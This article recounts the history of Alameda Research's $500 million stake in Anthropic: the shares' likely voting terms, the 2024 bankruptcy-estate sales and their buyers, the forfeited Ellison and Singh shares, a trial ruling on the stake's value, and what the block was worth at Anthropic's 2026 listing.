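Dario Amodei reportedly said in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. This is the most direct evidence about the stake's voting rights, but Amodei was speaking after Bankman-Fried's conviction and had an obvious reason to emphasise the distance between them. Anthropic's 2022 announcement didn't mention votes or board seats.

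Anthropic has taken large sums from other investors in exchange for non-voting stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none except where the law requires it. The two classes have the same claim on the company's value. Class N holders are mainly "strategic business partners", which probably means Amazon and Google. This doesn't prove that the shares Alameda bought in 2022 were also non-voting.

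Class N shares generally convert into Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Alameda's shares had a similar term, the buyers in 2024 could have gained voting rights that Alameda never had.

The stake probably also carried the usual right of preferred shares to be repaid first. If Anthropic had failed with cash still in the bank, Alameda would probably have been paid before the founders and staff. This right was worth most in 2022, when the company had no product.

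Alameda may have needed the approval of Anthropic's board to sell its shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes a warning from the company that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval "is void". Restrictions like this are common in private companies, so Alameda's shares probably came with one too, but a 2026 warning doesn't show what Alameda agreed to in 2021 or 2022.

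### Whether Alameda controlled Anthropic

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some people in the effective altruism movement asked whether FTX or Alameda held more than half the votes in Anthropic, and who would control the company if so. The question was reasonable at the time, because Alameda's $500 million was 71% of all the money Anthropic had announced raising, and neither the valuation nor the voting terms were public.

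The first answers were that control was extremely unlikely, because founders almost never sell more than half of a company in one funding round. One person used a reported valuation of $4 billion to estimate that all the Series B investors together held about 14%. That valuation was probably a little too high for April 2022, but the conclusion was right. For Alameda's $500 million to have bought half of Anthropic, the company would have to have been worth only $1 billion after the round:

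$1 billion − $580 million = $420 million before the round

This is less than Anthropic's Series A valuation a year earlier, which Forge estimates at $623 million. Adding Ellison's and Singh's money raises the figure only to $520 million. Even if every FTX-linked share had carried a vote, the group would have had roughly 15% of the votes.

An investor without votes can still influence a company, particularly if the company hopes for more of the investor's money. Bankman-Fried could have had some influence of this kind over Anthropic until FTX failed. He would have lost it along with his fortune, and the court-supervised managers who took over the shares had no more money to invest.

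Having to return the money was a more serious risk to Anthropic than losing control. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company try to recover payments it made while insolvent if it received too little in return. In the same discussion, someone suggested the FTX estate might argue that Alameda had overpaid for ideological reasons. A successful claim could have cost Anthropic much of the money it had raised. Once the shares rose in value, the estate had little reason to try, since selling them would bring in far more than the original $500 million.

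Alameda would have had even less power under Anthropic's 2026 structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company formed by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. If Alameda had kept its block as Class A stock, it would have shared the remaining 49.9% with every other Class A holder.

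### The two sales of 2024

The estate first tried to sell the shares in the first half of 2023. Forkast reported that the estate had paused the sale by the end of June. Anthropic had sold its Series C shares in May at $11.23 each, the same price Alameda had paid, so a sale at that price would have brought in $500 million, with no profit. By October, Google was paying $30 a share.

After the bankruptcy court approved the sale procedures in February 2024, the estate sold the whole block at about $30 a share:

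| Sale | Shares | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First, filed in March 2024 | 29,465,891 | $884 million |
| Second, later in 2024 | 15,073,349 | $452 million |
| **Total** | **44,539,240** | **$1.336 billion** |

The $500 million investment made a profit of $836 million. One participant in the 2022 discussion had expected the estate to struggle even to get its money back.

The largest buyer in the first sale was ATIC Third International Investment Company, linked to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that ATIC agreed to pay nearly $500 million, more than half the total. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked, agreed to pay nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity just over $44 million. Grigera Naón also lists the Ford Foundation among the buyers of the estate's shares. The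 largest buyer in the second sale was the venture firm G Squared, which paid $135 million for 4.5 million shares.

The Dubai property group DAMAC bought about 1.67 million shares for $50 million. DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, learned of the auction at 11:30 one night and had only a couple of hours to bid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

Grigera Naón describes the 2024 prices as "firesale prices". That is hard to reconcile with the $30 a share that Google paid in October 2023, when no bankruptcy was forcing a sale. The estate didn't sell below that last known price, though it may still have sold for less than the shares were worth, because Anthropic's prospects could have improved in the months between.

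### The shares that Ellison and Singh gave up

Ellison and Singh held their shares separately from Alameda and forfeited them to the government, so the estate did not sell them. *Business Insider* reported in September 2026, in an article summarised by Drecksler, that the US Marshals Service had sold the shares in 2025 to existing Anthropic investors at an undisclosed price.

Anthropic's prospectus supplies what appears to be the other half of the story. In October 2025 Anthropic bought 4,453,900 Series B shares from the US government and resold them the same day for about $627 million. The company did not name the person or people who had owned the shares before the government. The number of shares points strongly to Ellison and Singh:

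4,453,900 × $11.2261 = $49,999,927

This is within $100 of the $50 million that *Business Insider* says the pair invested. Both accounts also describe a government sale in 2025. If Anthropic resold the shares to its existing investors, *Business Insider* was describing the final buyers and Anthropic was describing its own role as intermediary. Only about $30 million of the April 2022 round came from investors outside the FTX group, so another defendant could have forfeited $50 million of Series B shares only after buying at least some of them later.

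The match also makes the $50 million figure more reliable, because the share count shows that it was almost exact and not a journalist's rounding. The count doesn't show how much each of the two invested.

The resale price works out at about $141 a share, nearly five times what the estate had received in 2024:

$627 million ÷ 4,453,900 = $140.78

It also falls within the $250 million to $1.1 billion range that outside analysts gave *Business Insider* for the shares' value at the time of the sale. The low end matches the cost of 4,453,900 shares at the March 2025 price of $56.09, so the analysts probably used the same share count.

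Anthropic received the $627 million from the new buyers, and may have paid the government a different amount. It is also unclear where the government's money went. According to Drecksler's summary, none of it had reached the FTX estate by the end of June 2026, and the Justice Department considers the details confidential. The government can return forfeited property to victims of a crime, so FTX customers could still receive some of the money.

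### What the jury could hear about the stake's value

Lawyers at Bankman-Fried's trial argued over Alameda's profit in October 2023, before the estate had sold any shares. Amazon had just promised to invest in Anthropic, and Forkast reported that the company was in early talks to raise another $2 billion. The defence wanted to use the new fundraising as evidence of Bankman-Fried's good judgment, and prosecutors called it irrelevant to whether he had stolen the money.

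Judge Lewis Kaplan sided with the prosecutors. The jury heard Peter Easton trace the $500 million from customer accounts to Anthropic, but the defence could not tell jurors how much the shares had risen in value.

The ruling hurt the defence. Prosecutors could describe billions of dollars of risky investments, and jurors who heard nothing about the most successful one might have assumed that most of the money was lost. But even if a gain could have answered the charges, this one would have been too small. At the price the estate eventually received, the shares covered only about a sixth of the $8 billion missing from customer accounts.

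Kaplan addressed this again when he sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, comparing him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and then asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay it back.

### What the block was worth at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. The ten-for-one split had turned Alameda's original block into 445 million shares, which Basis Desk valued at $43.28 billion. That is 32 times what the estate received for them and 87 times what Alameda paid.

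All buyers who kept their shares made the same 32-fold gain. The table shows what their 2024 purchases would have been worth at the first day's close.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Value on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC | Nearly $500 million | About $16 billion |
| G Squared | $135 million | About $4.4 billion |
| Jane Street | Nearly $100 million | About $3.2 billion |
| DAMAC | $50 million | About $1.6 billion |
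| Fidelity funds | Just over $44 million | About $1.4 billion |

Before the listing, Grigera Naón reported in *Fortune* that Jane Street had spent $1.34 billion on the shares and stood to gain $35 billion. Those figures are for the entire block. Jane Street bought only about a ninth of the first sale, so its gain was probably closer to $3 billion.

Sajwani's figure needs a similar correction because he also invested in every later funding round. Gulf News reported that he had bought shares for $50 million and now valued them at $3 billion. *Forbes* put his whole holding at $1.9 billion and attributed nearly three-quarters of it to the FTX purchase. That comes to about $1.4 billion, close to the estimate in the table.

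### Whether the estate sold too early

In his interview with *The New York Times* that month, Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy managers for selling the shares. He had a point on the numbers alone, since the shares were worth nearly $42 billion more on the first day of trading than the estate had sold them for. That difference was several times the shortfall in FTX's customer accounts.

The managers said they wanted to sell the shares to raise money to repay customers. In court filings reported by Blockworks, they asked permission to sell some or all of the shares in stages so that they could choose the best times. They also told the court they expected to repay customers in full, partly because of the Anthropic sale.

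Customers were owed fixed amounts in dollars, based on cryptocurrency prices in November 2022. They would have lost money if Anthropic had failed, but had a much weaker claim to the profit if it succeeded. They had also been waiting for more than a year. Holding the shares until the listing would have kept more than $1 billion of their repayment in one private company for another two and a half years.

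A more reasonable criticism is that the estate could have kept a small part of the block. Keeping a tenth would have reduced the 2024 proceeds by about $134 million, and those shares would have been worth $4.3 billion at the first day's close, more than three times what the estate received for the whole block. The managers had already gained once by pausing the sale in 2023. Still, the choice looks easy only in hindsight. The well-informed professional investors who bought the shares in 2024 were willing to pay about $30 a share.

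The $43 billion is also a paper value. To realize it, the estate would have had to sell 445 million shares, and selling that many quickly could have pushed the price down. According to Gulf News, the stock fell 9% on its second day of trading. That would have cut the block's value by about $3.9 billion, nearly three times the estate's total proceeds from selling it.
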